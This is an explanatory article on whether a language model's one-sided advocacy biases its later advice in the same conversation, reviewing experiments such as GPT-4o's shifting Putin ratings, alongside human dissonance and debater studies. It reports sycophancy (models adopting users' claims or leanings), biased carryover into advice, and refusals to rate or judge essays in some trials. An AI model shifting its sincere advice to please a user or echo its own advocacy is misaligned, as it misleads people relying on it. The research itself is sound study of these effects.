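# Whether arguing one side biases a language model's later advice in the same conversation

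## What would it mean for a model's advocacy to bias its later advice?

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, will argue either side of most questions on request. Users often ask for an argument and for advice in the same conversation, and the argument may then bias the advice.

Suppose a homebuyer is choosing between a fixed-rate mortgage, where the interest rate stays the same for an agreed period, and a variable-rate one, where it follows the market. The buyer asks a model for a persuasive letter in favour of the fixed rate, to show to a sceptical spouse, and the model writes a one-sided letter, as requested. The buyer then asks "should I take it?" and, after reading the answer, asks for a neutral explanation of the choice. The worry is that the second and third replies favour the fixed rate because the first one did.

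The evidence so far justifies the worry, within limits. Models' later ratings and choices often move toward a side they have just argued or read about. The shift is large in some models and almost absent in others, and occasionally it goes the other way. In most experiments, models give a number, a yes or no, or a pick from a list, on subjects such as politicians, moral dilemmas and trivia, so the size of the effect on advice like the buyer's is still largely a guess.

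### What the model reads before each reply

A chat model keeps no opinion between replies. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for software developers, describes each request to a model as independent and stateless, so the developer's program continues a conversation by sending the earlier messages again with the new one. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, describes the same arrangement and adds that developers can write earlier replies themselves and send them as the model's. Both companies now offer to store the conversation on their servers, but this only changes who keeps the transcript. OpenAI still bills the developer for all the earlier text with each request.

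When the buyer asks "should I take it?", the model reads the request for the letter, the letter itself and the new question, in that order. This text is its context, which is everything a model reads before it produces its next reply, including its own earlier replies. The model's general knowledge of mortgages is stored in its trained parameters. Writing the letter doesn't change these, so a new conversation would start with the same parameters.

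A standard chat model carries only the visible transcript from one turn to the next. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose a secret word and host the game. Partway through, they split the conversation into copies, asked the model in one copy to reveal its word, and asked in each of the others whether the word was a particular candidate. Standard chat models failed to stick to a single word, whatever their size. They are bound to fail, because if the transcript fits two different secret words, the model's reply has the same probabilities in both cases, yet the rules require different replies. The same holds for a private verdict on mortgages. If the model "really" favoured the variable rate while it wrote the letter, and none of that reached the transcript, its next reply cannot draw on it. The model has to form a view again, with the letter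 in front of it.

Many recent models write out reasoning before they reply, and the user may never see it. Baldelli and colleagues describe chat interfaces that discard this reasoning between turns, and an earlier Anthropic guide, *Understanding the context window*, describes the same practice. Newer systems can keep the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Claude can build on its reasoning from earlier turns when the developer's code sends that reasoning back, and OpenAI has a similar setting for some of its models. When the buyer asks for advice, the context might therefore still include a note that the fixed rate is a poor deal because the buyer plans to move in two years, or a page of planning on how to make the fixed rate sound irresistible. The model would reread either one along with the rest of the conversation.

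### Advocate, adviser and explainer

The buyer has asked for three different jobs. The letter is assigned advocacy, which is one-sided persuasion that a model writes because it was asked to, regardless of what it would say if asked for its own view. A good letter may leave out the charge for repaying early, but an adviser has to take it into account. The adviser also has to weigh how long the buyer expects to keep the loan and how large a rise in payments the buyer could absorb, then recommend something or explain why no recommendation is possible. The neutral explainer should describe both loans in a way that a supporter of either would accept as fair, without recommending anything.

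Bias looks different in a recommendation than in an explanation meant to be neutral. An adviser who recommends the fixed rate may be right, so the recommendation alone doesn't show bias. In the explanation, bias appears in which facts come first, how much space each loan gets and which loan's drawbacks are played down. A single rating can miss all of these.

Writing the letter is not in itself dishonest. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones. A sincere assertion is a genuine first-person claim that something is true, while a performative assertion is one that both parties know does not directly express the speaker's own views. A persuasive essay written at the user's request counts as performative, but an answer to "Should I take it?" is a sincere assertion. Anthropic also wants the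 model to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to avoid creating false impressions through selective emphasis, which is close to what the neutral explainer does.

These statements describe what the company hopes for. Only testing can show whether a model's second reply actually drops the advocate's selection of facts. The transcript contains what the model needs to discount the letter, because the buyer's request for a one-sided letter appears directly above it.

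### Measuring carryover

Carryover is the difference that earlier advocacy makes to a later answer, measured against the answer given without it:

carryover = average later answer after the advocacy − average later answer in the control condition

The control condition is the same later question asked after an unrelated task or no earlier task. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison, between a model's answer with accumulated text in its context and its answer with none. By this measure, the stated positions of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, shifted in 54.7 percent of cases after a ten-round debate with another model about moral and safety questions, and in 13.5 percent after it read long texts on political subjects. Both figures come from forced choices or ratings, and the two tasks used different questions,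 so they give only a rough sense of the range.

Some changes in a model's advice are noise, because models choose their words partly at random and small changes in a prompt can alter an answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured this noise with a baseline in which the model answered a second time without seeing its first answer or receiving new information. They compared every other condition with that baseline. They also note that, unlike in experiments on people, researchers can record a model's initial view without leaving it any memory of having given one. In the mortgage case, that means asking "should I take it?" in a separate copy of the conversation. Asking it before the letter in the same conversation would leave the model's answer in the context, where it could affect everything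 after it.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose researchers run 150 separate conversations. At the end of each, they ask the model what this buyer should do, on a scale from 1 (definitely take the variable rate) to 7 (definitely take the fixed rate). Before that question, the model writes an email to a plumber in 50 conversations, the letter for the fixed rate in another 50, and a letter against the fixed rate in the last 50. The ratings within each group have a spread (standard deviation) of 0.9.

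| Earlier task | Average rating | Carryover | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to a plumber (control) | 4.2 | none, by definition | none |
| Letter for the fixed rate | 5.1 | +0.9 | 1.0 |
| Letter against the fixed rate | 3.6 | −0.6 | −0.67 |

The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups, so it can be compared across studies that use different scales. Without the control group, a reader would measure the first letter's effect from the midpoint of 4 and get 1.1, although the model already leaned 0.2 toward the fixed rate before it argued anything. The average of 3.6 after the opposing letter would look like fairly balanced advice, although it is 0.6 below the control average. And if the buyer's circumstances led the control group to average 6.5, a rating of 6.5 after the letter would be a strong recommendation with no carryover.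 *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) used this three-group design with real essays, and its control group wrote about the normal distribution.

Taking a position can also push a model's later answers in the opposite direction. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, fixed a model's yes or no to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured the effect on its answer to a different question about chess. Often the second answer moved away from the first. In one small model, the two answers moved together for 12 percent of question pairs when the standing instructions cast the model as a survey respondent, and for 81 percent when they cast it as an assistant. These one-word answers are very different from a letter and a consultation. Still, the results are a reason to look at each topic separately, because large shifts in opposite directions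 can average out to near zero.

### When a shift is a fault

A useful adviser has to be able to change its answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a change by the support the model had when it made the change, not by whether the new answer is correct. A model can reach a correct answer without good evidence, or a wrong one with it. In the buyer's case, this standard means asking whether the letter gave the model any reason to think better of the fixed rate.

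Mostly it cannot have done. Call H the claim that the fixed rate suits this buyer, E everything the model has to go on (its training and the facts the buyer supplied), and L the letter. The model produced L from E, the request and some randomness in the choice of words. For a given E, then, the letter is exactly as likely if H is true as if H is false. Bayes' rule gives the odds on H after the letter:

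odds(H given E and L) = [P(L given E and H) ÷ P(L given E and not H)] × odds(H given E)

The ratio in brackets equals 1, so the letter should leave the odds where they were.

A gap between the "for" and "against" groups is better evidence of a fault than a shift in either group alone. A shift in one group could be an improvement, because real models do not work out everything that their training implies, and writing a letter may bring up a consideration that a quick answer would have skipped. This could explain a shift after either letter, but in the invented example the two groups have identical facts and end up 1.5 points apart, so the two results cannot both be the right reading of the evidence.

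Facts that the buyer adds along the way can justify a change in advice. If the request for the letter mentions that the buyer's income is irregular and that higher payments would be hard to meet, an adviser should count that in favor of the fixed rate. A fair control has to include the same facts without the letter, or the measurement will mix sensible updating with bias. Asking for a case for the fixed rate may also be evidence that the buyer dislikes risk, although it is weak evidence when the letter is meant for a spouse.

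The order of the facts should not matter either. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* applies this standard to criminal evidence. GPT-4o and the later GPT-5.2 both gave higher guilt ratings for the same evidence when the incriminating items came last, though the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2.

A model that resists influence can also resist good information. Shapira and colleagues gave models factual questions along with a claim that contradicted the model's own answer, and half of these claims were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 percent of the time. When the claim came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5. A model that isn't swayed by a letter it wrote may also disregard the buyer's irregular income.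 However, the study used multiple-choice questions with known answers, which mortgage questions seldom have.

### Three explanations

If the buyer's advice does lean, researchers have three candidate causes for it.

A context effect is a shift toward the content or tone of earlier text, regardless of who wrote it or why. Models generate text by predicting what comes next from what came before, so a page of praise for fixed rates makes further praise more likely. If the bias is a context effect, the buyer could paste in a bank's brochure, ask the same question and get the same tilted answer. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026), one-sided arguments placed in the prompt sharply raised agreement in most settings, without the model writing a letter first.

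Self-commitment is a shift toward an earlier position because that position appears in the conversation as the model's own. Since the shift depends on authorship, the same letter should affect the model's later advice more when it appears in the model's turn than in the buyer's. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) found this kind of shift in judgments on moral dilemmas, strong in older models and much weaker in newer ones.

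Sycophancy is a shift toward what the user appears to believe or want to hear. If that explains the bias, the letter matters only as a clue to the buyer's views. The advice should lean just as far toward the fixed rate if the buyer had said "I'm keen on the fixed rate" and ordered no letter. It should lean toward the variable rate if the buyer had explained that the letter was for a debating class and that the variable rate looked better. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, a 2025 paper, fits this account in one respect, since it found that models matched a user's political perspective more only when they could infer it from the conversation.

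Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object to treating the first of these explanations as a rival to the others, because everything that influences a model's reply within a conversation does so through the context. They are right about the mechanics, but the explanations still differ over which feature of the context affects the reply when an experimenter changes it: the words of the letter, the label identifying who wrote it, or the signs of what the user wants. More than one of these features can matter at once.

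The predictions differ most clearly at the buyer's third message, which asks for a neutral explanation. If sycophancy caused the lean, it should shrink, because the buyer now wants balance. If a context effect caused it, the request should not reduce it, because the letter is still in the conversation. Self-commitment could increase the lean, because by then the transcript contains a letter and a recommendation that are both attributed to the model.

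## Does writing a one-sided essay change how a model then rates the subject?

Writing a one-sided essay changed how GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT in 2024, rated the essay's subject. In an experiment run that autumn and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, Lehr and colleagues had the model write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him as a leader. Ratings rose after a favourable essay and fell after a hostile one, by about 0.7 of a point each way on a seven-point scale, even though the researchers had told the model not to base its ratings on the essay. As in the homebuyer's case, the same person asked for a one-sided text and then asked what the model thought in the same conversation, but here the model gave ratings rather than advice.

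### What GPT-4o read before it rated Putin

Each run was a new conversation in the ChatGPT web interface, with the memory feature switched off. In the opening message, the researchers said they were preparing materials for a future study and wanted an essay of about 600 words presenting Putin as either a good or a bad leader. They said the model could "freely choose" the side, but that they already had a few essays against Putin and needed more in his favour. Half of the Putin conversations had this version and the other half had the reverse. Psychologists use similar wording to get people to argue a particular side while feeling that they chose it. In a control group of conversations, the researchers asked for an essay on the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve of statistics.

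The next message, the same in every condition, introduced an unrelated task, estimating some of Putin's qualities. It added, "Please do not base your answers on the prior task", and told the model to give its true perceptions instead, drawing on its broad knowledge of Putin and the world. Lehr and colleagues included this instruction because a model just asked for a pro-Putin essay might guess that the person asking admires Putin, and rate him accordingly. The cover story about study materials also works against that guess.

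The model then rated Putin from 1 to 7 on four questions: how good a leader he is overall, how positive or negative he is for Russia, how effective his economic policies have been, and how visionary or short-sighted he is. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation, so the model had the essay in its context but none of its other ratings.

In earlier trial runs, GPT-4o seemed to rate Putin more harshly on some accounts and days than on others, perhaps because OpenAI was serving different versions of the model. The researchers therefore ran the conversations in sets of one from each group, with each set on the same account and day, so that these differences would affect all the groups equally.

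### How far the ratings moved

The first study had 50 conversations in each group, 150 in all. These are the average ratings:

| Question (1 to 7) | After the favourable essay | After the control essay | After the hostile essay | Gap between the Putin essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership | 4.71 | 3.91 | 3.17 | 1.54 |
| Good or bad for Russia | 4.57 | 3.03 | 2.44 | 2.13 |
| Economic effectiveness | 5.23 | 4.67 | 4.07 | 1.16 |
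| Visionary or short-sighted | 5.16 | 5.05 | 4.44 | 0.72 |

Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) reported the result in the top row as a shift of 1.5 points. On that scale 3 means "slightly bad", 4 means "neither good nor bad" and 5 means "slightly good", so the model rated Putin a slightly bad leader in one conversation and close to a slightly good one in another. Ratings on the Russia question also crossed the midpoint. Ratings on the vision question rose by only 0.11 after praise, which could easily be chance, but they did change after criticism.

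Averaged over the four questions, carryover was +0.75 after the favourable essay and −0.64 after the hostile one. The two groups share a shift of only about +0.06, and the rest depends on which side the researchers requested.

Lehr and colleagues instead report their main results as one combined score. They put the four ratings on a common scale, averaged them, and rescaled the average so that 0 is the mean of all 150 conversations and 1 is one standard deviation. The average score was +1.04 after the favourable essay, 0.00 in the control group and −1.03 after the hostile essay. The effect size d was 2.2 for the favourable essay against the control, 1.8 for the hostile essay against the control, and 3.8 between the two Putin essays. They note that these effects are much larger than those in comparable experiments on people.

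Cohen's d is a poor measure of how far the model moved, because the spread within each group comes from a single model answering the same question repeatedly. The gap between the groups' ratings of Putin's overall leadership was 1.54 points and the standard deviation was about 0.47, which gives a d of 3.3. If the raters had been people who disagreed about Putin, with a standard deviation of, say, 1.5 points, the same gap would have given a d of about 1.

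The trial runs contain more extreme examples. In one, on the Egyptian president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, all 15 conversations in which the model nominally chose to write a favourable essay ended in a rating of 5, and all 10 control conversations with the same free-choice wording ended in a rating of 4. The shift was one point, but d could not be calculated because the spread was zero. In another, on whether Putin is good for Russia, a gap of 2.9 points gave a d of 18.8. Combining four questions into one score also reduces noise, which helps explain why the combined d of 3.8 is higher than the d for any single question.

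The 150 runs, or the 900 in the second study, are enough to estimate quite precisely how GPT-4o responded to these prompts. More runs of the same prompts would not show how it responds to a differently worded request or a different subject.

### Choosing a side and being ordered to argue it

The second study had 150 conversations in each of six groups. Half of them used the free-choice wording again. In the others the researchers told the model that it must write a pro-Putin essay, or an anti-Putin one, and added that they insisted. Each wording also had its own control group, again writing about the normal distribution. On the combined scale the results were:

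| Essay | Ordered | "Free choice" |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Hostile | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The model's ratings after favourable and hostile essays differed by an average of 1.04 scale points over the four questions when it was ordered to write the essay, and by 1.39 when it had a nominal choice. The 1.39 figure matches the first study, which used the same nominal-choice wording. The buyer who says "write me a letter in favour of the fixed rate" is giving an order, so the smaller figure is more relevant.

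Lehr and colleagues took the extra shift when GPT-4o had a choice as a sign that it imitates the human drive to keep one's views consistent with one's actions. If the essay affected the ratings only because praise in the context makes more praise likely, they reasoned, having a choice should make no difference. In people it makes a great deal of difference, because someone who argued a side under orders can attribute the argument to the orders. The researchers say their interpretation doesn't imply consciousness.

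A simpler explanation would be that the model writes better essays when it has a choice and then responds to the better arguments. To check this, the researchers had another model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, rate all 600 Putin essays from the second study on how favourable the writer seemed toward Putin, how positive the essay was, how clear it was, and how satisfying it would be to a reader who already agreed. The differences were small. Favourable essays scored 6.41 out of 7 for positivity under free choice and 6.28 under orders. Hostile essays were also slightly more positive under free choice (1.14 against 1.04), which would not explain why they lowered the model's ratings of Putin further. Free choice widened the gap in those ratings between the two essay groups by 0.56 standard deviations before the researchers adjusted for essay quality, and by 0.53 afterwards.

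This check is reasonable, but almost all the scores are at one end of the scale or the other, so they can't separate a good essay from a very good one. It also doesn't measure persuasiveness, the quality that matters most here. Claude refused to call pro-Putin essays persuasive in an early trial, and the researchers replaced that question with the one about a satisfied reader.

The prompts differ in more than whether they offer a choice. The free-choice version mentions both sides and explains why the researchers want one of them, while the no-choice version names only one side and requires it. This wording is still in the context when the model gives its ratings. Cummins and colleagues object on these grounds, arguing that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can have extreme and unintuitive effects on a model's answers, even without anything like a sense of self. They also found that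 GPT-4o's ratings followed the slant of an essay regardless of who had written it. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) say that new data invalidate this finding and that they had only ever claimed mimicry.

Another worry is that the model may be repeating the result of a known experiment. Textbooks describe studies of this kind in detail, and the free-choice wording closely resembles theirs. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested for this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a group unanimously gives an obviously wrong answer before the subject answers. The open model gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group when the prompt presented the task as routine, but it conformed in 83 percent of trials when the prompt named the Asch experiment. Two Llama models hardly conformed in either case. Lehr and colleagues never named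 their experiment, so simple recall looks less likely, though Bose tested different models on a different effect and did not include essay writing.

The effect of choice was also less consistent than the shift toward the essay's position. Lehr and colleagues ran twelve small pilot studies before settling on the final design, and all twelve showed a large shift toward the essay's position. The extra effect of choice was clear in the first two, unclear in the next two, and after that appeared only for some questions and wordings. In the second main study, free choice increased the favourable essay's effect on the Russia question by about half a point but barely changed the ratings of Putin's vision. For users who want to know whether arguing one side biases later advice, the important finding is that ratings shift even when the model is told which side to argue.

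### Telling the model to ignore the essay

Telling the model to disregard the essay probably reduced the carryover but didn't remove it. One pilot had Putin as the subject and used the free-choice and ordered prompts and the same four questions as the main studies, without this instruction. The next pilot added it. The effect size between the favourable and hostile essays fell from 5.2 to 2.3 with the ordered prompts, and from 6.6 to 4.0 with the free-choice prompts. Each group had only 20 conversations, and the ratings varied more in the pilot with the instruction, which lowers the effect size even if the averages don't change.

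The earliest pilot, which asked only about overall leadership and had no instruction to disregard the essay, showed a similar pattern in raw points. The gap between the two Putin essays was 2.36 points when the model was told which essay to write and 3.04 when it was given a free choice. In the second main study, which included the instruction, the gaps on the same question were less than half as large, at 0.98 and 1.46. The instruction wasn't the only difference, though. The prompts also changed, the model could remember things across conversations in the pilot, and the researchers suspected that OpenAI had updated GPT-4o between the two studies.

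The published figures may understate the shift an ordinary user of GPT-4o would have seen. The buyer is unlikely to say "ignore that letter and tell me what you really think" before asking for advice. Going straight to the next question is closer to the earliest pilots, where the model's ratings shifted more.

Telling the model that chance had picked its side didn't help much either. In one version of the last pilot, the researchers told GPT-4o that they had randomly assigned it to write for or against Putin. A side chosen at random carries no information about Putin, yet the effect size between the essays was 3.1. That was about the same as the 3.0 in the group that simply received an order, and below the 4.2 in the free-choice group.

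A more promising remedy may be to have the model acknowledge, before it gives a rating, whether it chose what to write. In one pilot, writing a hostile essay to order about the Chinese leader Xi Jinping lowered the model's rating of his leadership by 1.85 points. In a later pilot, the researchers added a short exchange with this acknowledgement between the essay and the rating, and the drop was 0.93. Perhaps saying "I was told to write this" makes it easier for a model to set the essay aside. But the drop also shrank in the free-choice group, from 2.05 to 1.40, and the researchers had also begun to encourage ratings in half points, so the acknowledgement may not explain the whole change. Each group had 20 conversations.

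In their last pilot, Lehr and colleagues ran the experiment through OpenAI's API, which developers' programs use, instead of the ChatGPT website. There GPT-4o often refused to rate Putin at all after the essay on the normal distribution. In the control group with the ordered wording, it declined the leadership and Russia questions in all 20 conversations. After an essay about Putin, it mostly answered. The researchers found this mysterious and, lacking a usable control group, moved the main studies to the website. Arguing about a subject might make a model more willing to give any verdict on it, a kind of carryover that averages can't capture. Nobody has tested whether a model that would normally suggest the buyer talk to a mortgage adviser would recommend a loan after writing the letter.

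### Other subjects, other models and other questions

For some subjects, an ordered hostile essay moved GPT-4o's later rating much more than an ordered favourable one. In the Xi pilot, the hostile essay lowered the leadership rating by 1.85 points, while the favourable one raised it by only 0.33. The control rating was already 5.1, which left less room for an increase, but that can't be the whole reason, because El-Sisi's control rating was 4.1, close to the middle of the scale, and his rating still fell by 1.83 after the hostile essay and rose by only 0.17 after the favourable one. A study that ordered only favourable essays about these two men would have found small shifts, although under free choice the favourable El-Sisi essay raised the rating by a full point.

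How much a model shifts may depend partly on how settled its view is. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) gave models arguments for or against political statements, in a single message or over several turns, and measured how far their stance moved. Models changed position on topics such as punishment, civil obedience, and whether it is foolish to be proud of one's country of birth, but hardly moved on the claim that no one can feel naturally homosexual.

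Bose found a similar contrast with anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull a later estimate toward it. An irrelevant number had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's estimates of real quantities it knew, but a nearly total effect on its estimates of invented ones. As Bose notes, following the only available clue about an unknown quantity may be sensible. Putin is among the best-documented people alive, but the training data doesn't cover whether a fixed rate suits one particular buyer. The mortgage question could therefore be more open to influence than the Putin questions were, though this is a guess from two indirect results.

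*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* gave five open models short arguments on one side of 30 historical, political and religious questions. One version of the prompt said the model had already agreed with each argument, which is a rough substitute for the model having argued the case itself. When asked directly whether it agreed with the viewpoint, gpt-oss-120B agreed on 57 percent of the questions in this version, compared with 40 percent when the prompt listed the arguments as plain text and 3 percent when it had no arguments.

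But when the researcher asked the models to confirm the viewpoint with a yes or no, all five stayed neutral on practically every question, with or without arguments. Under another question format, the same arguments had shifted agreement by more than 50 percentage points. A null result from a format that elicits neutral answers is therefore weak evidence of how the model would respond in a freer one, and a large shift in agreement may not carry over to a paragraph of advice. Arguments taken from a different question had less effect, which the researcher interprets as evidence that the shift comes mostly from the arguments' content.

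The model did not write the one-sided text itself in any of these experiments. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) comes closer. It first recorded each model's stance on a topic, using ten answers on a seven-point scale, and then had the same model write a specific claim contradicting that stance, to use as conflicting evidence. But a single claim is much shorter than a 600-word essay, and the setup resembles a challenge to the model's view more than a writing task from a user.

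No one appears to have repeated the Putin experiment, which used GPT-4o, with a newer model or with one that reasons at length before it answers. The indirect evidence about newer models is mixed. Wang and Koch found that they were much less attached to positions labelled as their own, which suggests a smaller shift. But Geng and colleagues saw GPT-5 change its stated positions in more than half of cases after debates with another model. This evidence doesn't justify applying GPT-4o's 1.04-point shift to a current model, or assuming that the problem has gone away.

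The larger gap is that, as far as the published work shows, nobody has had a model argue an assigned side and then measured the advice it gives someone making a decision, or the fairness of its neutral explanation. Rating Putin is a judgment of a public figure, whereas the buyer's question involves specific facts, such as the length of the loan, the early repayment charge, and how much of a rise in payments the household could afford. Those facts could keep the advice from shifting, or they could give a biased model more to select from.

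GPT-4o gave a written answer with each rating, and Lehr and colleagues put the transcripts of all their conversations online. They used the written answers mainly to catch mismatches, such as a score of 3.5 next to a description of Putin as "slightly to somewhat bad", which implies 2.5. Nobody seems to have checked those answers for which facts about Putin the model mentioned or left out after praising him.

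## Is this the effect people show after arguing an assigned side?

People also move toward a side they are told to argue. Lehr and colleagues modeled the Putin experiment on induced-compliance studies, in which people argue against their own view and then report their attitude. Mainly because GPT-4o's ratings moved further when it had a nominal choice of essay, they concluded that it imitates people. Psychologists have good evidence that arguing a side shifts the arguer's attitude, but much weaker evidence that free choice enlarges the shift. A replication with thousands of students found no effect of choice.

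### One dollar or twenty

*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) starts from two earlier studies by Janis and King, who had people improvise a speech for a view they disagreed with. The speakers' opinions moved toward the view they had argued for, and moved further than those of people who only heard the speech or read out a prepared text. Janis and King thought the speakers had convinced themselves by thinking up new arguments, a process psychologists now call self-persuasion.

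Festinger and Carlsmith tested a different explanation. Their 71 participants, all male Stanford students, each spent half an hour filling and emptying a tray of spools with one hand, then another half hour giving 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then claimed to be short of an assistant and asked students to stand in by telling the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Some students got one dollar for this and others got twenty. They praised the tasks to a young woman in the waiting room who was secretly working for the researchers. A control group never met her.

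All the students then talked to an interviewer who appeared to be surveying participants for the psychology department and did not know which group they were in. On a scale from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely interesting), the tasks' average rating was −0.45 in the control group, +1.35 among students paid one dollar, and −0.05 among students paid twenty dollars. The difference between the one-dollar group and the control group corresponds to an effect size of about 0.8.

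Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance accounts for the odd result that the better-paid students changed their minds less. Someone who believes one thing and has publicly said the opposite holds two thoughts that clash, and can ease the clash by changing the belief. Good reasons for having said it, such as a large payment, ease it too. If D is the total weight of the thoughts that clash with what the person said, and C the total weight of those that fit with it, the dissonance depends on

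D ÷ (D + C)

As an invented example, suppose that knowing the tasks were dull has a weight of 4. If a dollar has a weight of 1, the ratio is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8. If twenty dollars has a weight of 12, the ratio is 4 ÷ (4 + 12), or 0.25. The theory therefore predicts the largest change of mind when the reward is just enough to get the person to speak.

Bem's self-perception theory, from the 1960s, explains the same ratings without inner conflict. It holds that people work out their attitudes partly by looking at what they have done, much as an onlooker would. A student who praised the tasks for one dollar sees no obvious reason for having done so except liking them, while a student who got twenty dollars can explain the praise by the money. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, an article on how avatars influence the people who use them, reports that psychologists came to accept both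 theories, applying self-perception to people whose attitude was vague to begin with and dissonance to people who have acted against a firm belief.

By that division, dissonance is a poor explanation for GPT-4o's behavior. Its control rating of Putin's leadership was close to the middle of the scale, so neither essay plainly contradicted it. Self-perception fits better, at least on the surface, because the transcript contains a page of the model's own praise for Putin. But the transcript also contains the researchers' request for that praise, which ought to account for it just as the twenty dollars accounted for what the participants said.

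The model experiment also lacks a safeguard that Festinger and Carlsmith had. They could send students to a stranger in another room, who had a different purpose, because the students would keep their opinions. Lehr and colleagues could not move GPT-4o to a new conversation, because it would no longer have had the essay in its context. They could only announce an unrelated task in the same conversation, so they were less able to rule out that the ratings were meant to please the person asking.

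### Free choice in 39 laboratories

Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of payment. They reminded some participants that they could refuse to write an essay and simply told others to write it, and they usually reported a larger attitude change among those reminded that they could refuse. Many of these experiments were small. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) was based on a 1983 experiment with ten people in each group and an effect size of 2.4. Reviews that pooled many such studies found average effect sizes of 0.5 and 0.8.

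The replication recruited 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries, and the main analysis covers 3,822 of them. In nearly all the laboratories, the topic was a rise in tuition fees. Most students had given their opinion of the rise at least a week earlier, in a survey that also covered other subjects. In the laboratory, two groups spent up to five minutes typing arguments in favour of the rise, supposedly for a university committee. The experimenter told one of these groups to begin. The other group heard that taking part was voluntary, agreed aloud and signed a form. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to look into.

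| Average, on scales from 1 to 9 | Argued for higher fees, free to refuse | Argued for higher fees, under orders | Wrote about other policies, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How free they felt to refuse | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for higher fees, earlier survey | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support for higher fees, after writing | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |

Students who heard the reminder felt much freer to refuse, but it made no difference to their attitudes. The effect size for choice was −0.03 (95 percent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), which rules out an effect as large as the earlier reviews reported. Arguing for higher fees did affect attitudes. Students who argued for the rise by choice ended up about half a point more favourable to it than students who wrote about other policies (d = 0.26), but they were still firmly against it.

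In the study by Vaidis and colleagues, students who argued for higher fees also reported more discomfort and inner conflict than those who wrote about other policies, which doesn't fit a self-perception account. But the discomfort doesn't seem to have caused the change in attitude. Among the students who chose to argue for the rise, those who felt more discomfort ended up less favourable to it. Vaidis and colleagues could not rule out self-persuasion, in which students who spend five minutes thinking up reasons for a policy find some of them convincing.

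*Was this Registered Report pilot tested?* criticizes the replication, pointing out that the published report never mentions a pilot. In *When replication fails*, Sleegers (2024) replies to critics that the team wanted to test whether one widely used procedure gives reliable results, not to refute dissonance theory. Choice may still matter in some other set-up. The replication is still the most relevant human evidence available for a comparison with GPT-4o, because it used an essay task, a request with a cover story, and wording that varied how much freedom participants had.

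Lehr and colleagues described GPT-4o's shift when ordered to argue a side as unusual by human standards, and its extra shift when given a choice as humanlike. But the students also shifted when ordered to argue a side, and having a choice did not increase their shift.

GPT-4o's shift is also less unusual in size than it looks. The model's effect sizes are far larger than those in people partly because one model's repeated answers vary so little. Writing an assigned essay moved GPT-4o by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and arguing for higher fees moved the students by about half a point on a nine-point scale. Those shifts are roughly 9 percent of the length of the model's scale and 6 percent of the students'. The comparison is loose, because the students would have to pay the fees and started near the bottom of their scale.

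### Debaters and litigants

Competitive debating is a stronger form of advocacy than typing arguments for five minutes. Organisers assign sides at random, so debaters' prior beliefs cannot determine which side they argue. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied experienced debaters at international competitions and found that arguing a side shifted their factual beliefs toward it and raised their confidence in it. An earlier version, *Self-Persuasion* (2019), describes two competitions in which the debaters learned their side shortly before the debate and the researchers paid them for truthful answers. The debaters also became more willing to donate money to causes that fitted their side.

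The effects were smaller than those in laboratory experiments, but neither an hour of exchanging arguments with the other side nor a tenfold increase in the payment for accuracy removed them. The debaters' experience suggests that hearing the other side may not be enough to undo the effects, at least in people, so the homebuyer may not be able to cancel out a letter for the fixed rate by asking for one against it. The extra payment is roughly comparable to the instruction to set the Putin essay aside, which didn't stop GPT-4o's ratings from shifting either.

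Research on litigants comes closest to answering the buyer's second question. In mock negotiations over a road accident, undergraduates and law students took opposing sides of the claim, predicted what it was worth and judged what settlement would be fair. Both answers leaned toward the side they were playing, and the larger the bias, the less likely they were to settle. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff describe such biases as a major cause of failed negotiations. They found that a simple intervention reduced the biases and helped the two sides settle.

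People can carry advocacy into a practical estimate even when doing so hurts them. Clients ask advisers what a claim is worth, for example, and a negotiator who misjudges this can miss a settlement that would have left both sides better off. But debaters and litigants also want to win, and nobody has shown that a model writing a letter for a homebuyer has a comparable motive. The role studies also measured the advocates' own beliefs, donations and estimates, whereas the buyer wants the advocate's advice on the buyer's own decision.

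### Does sensitivity to choice require a self?
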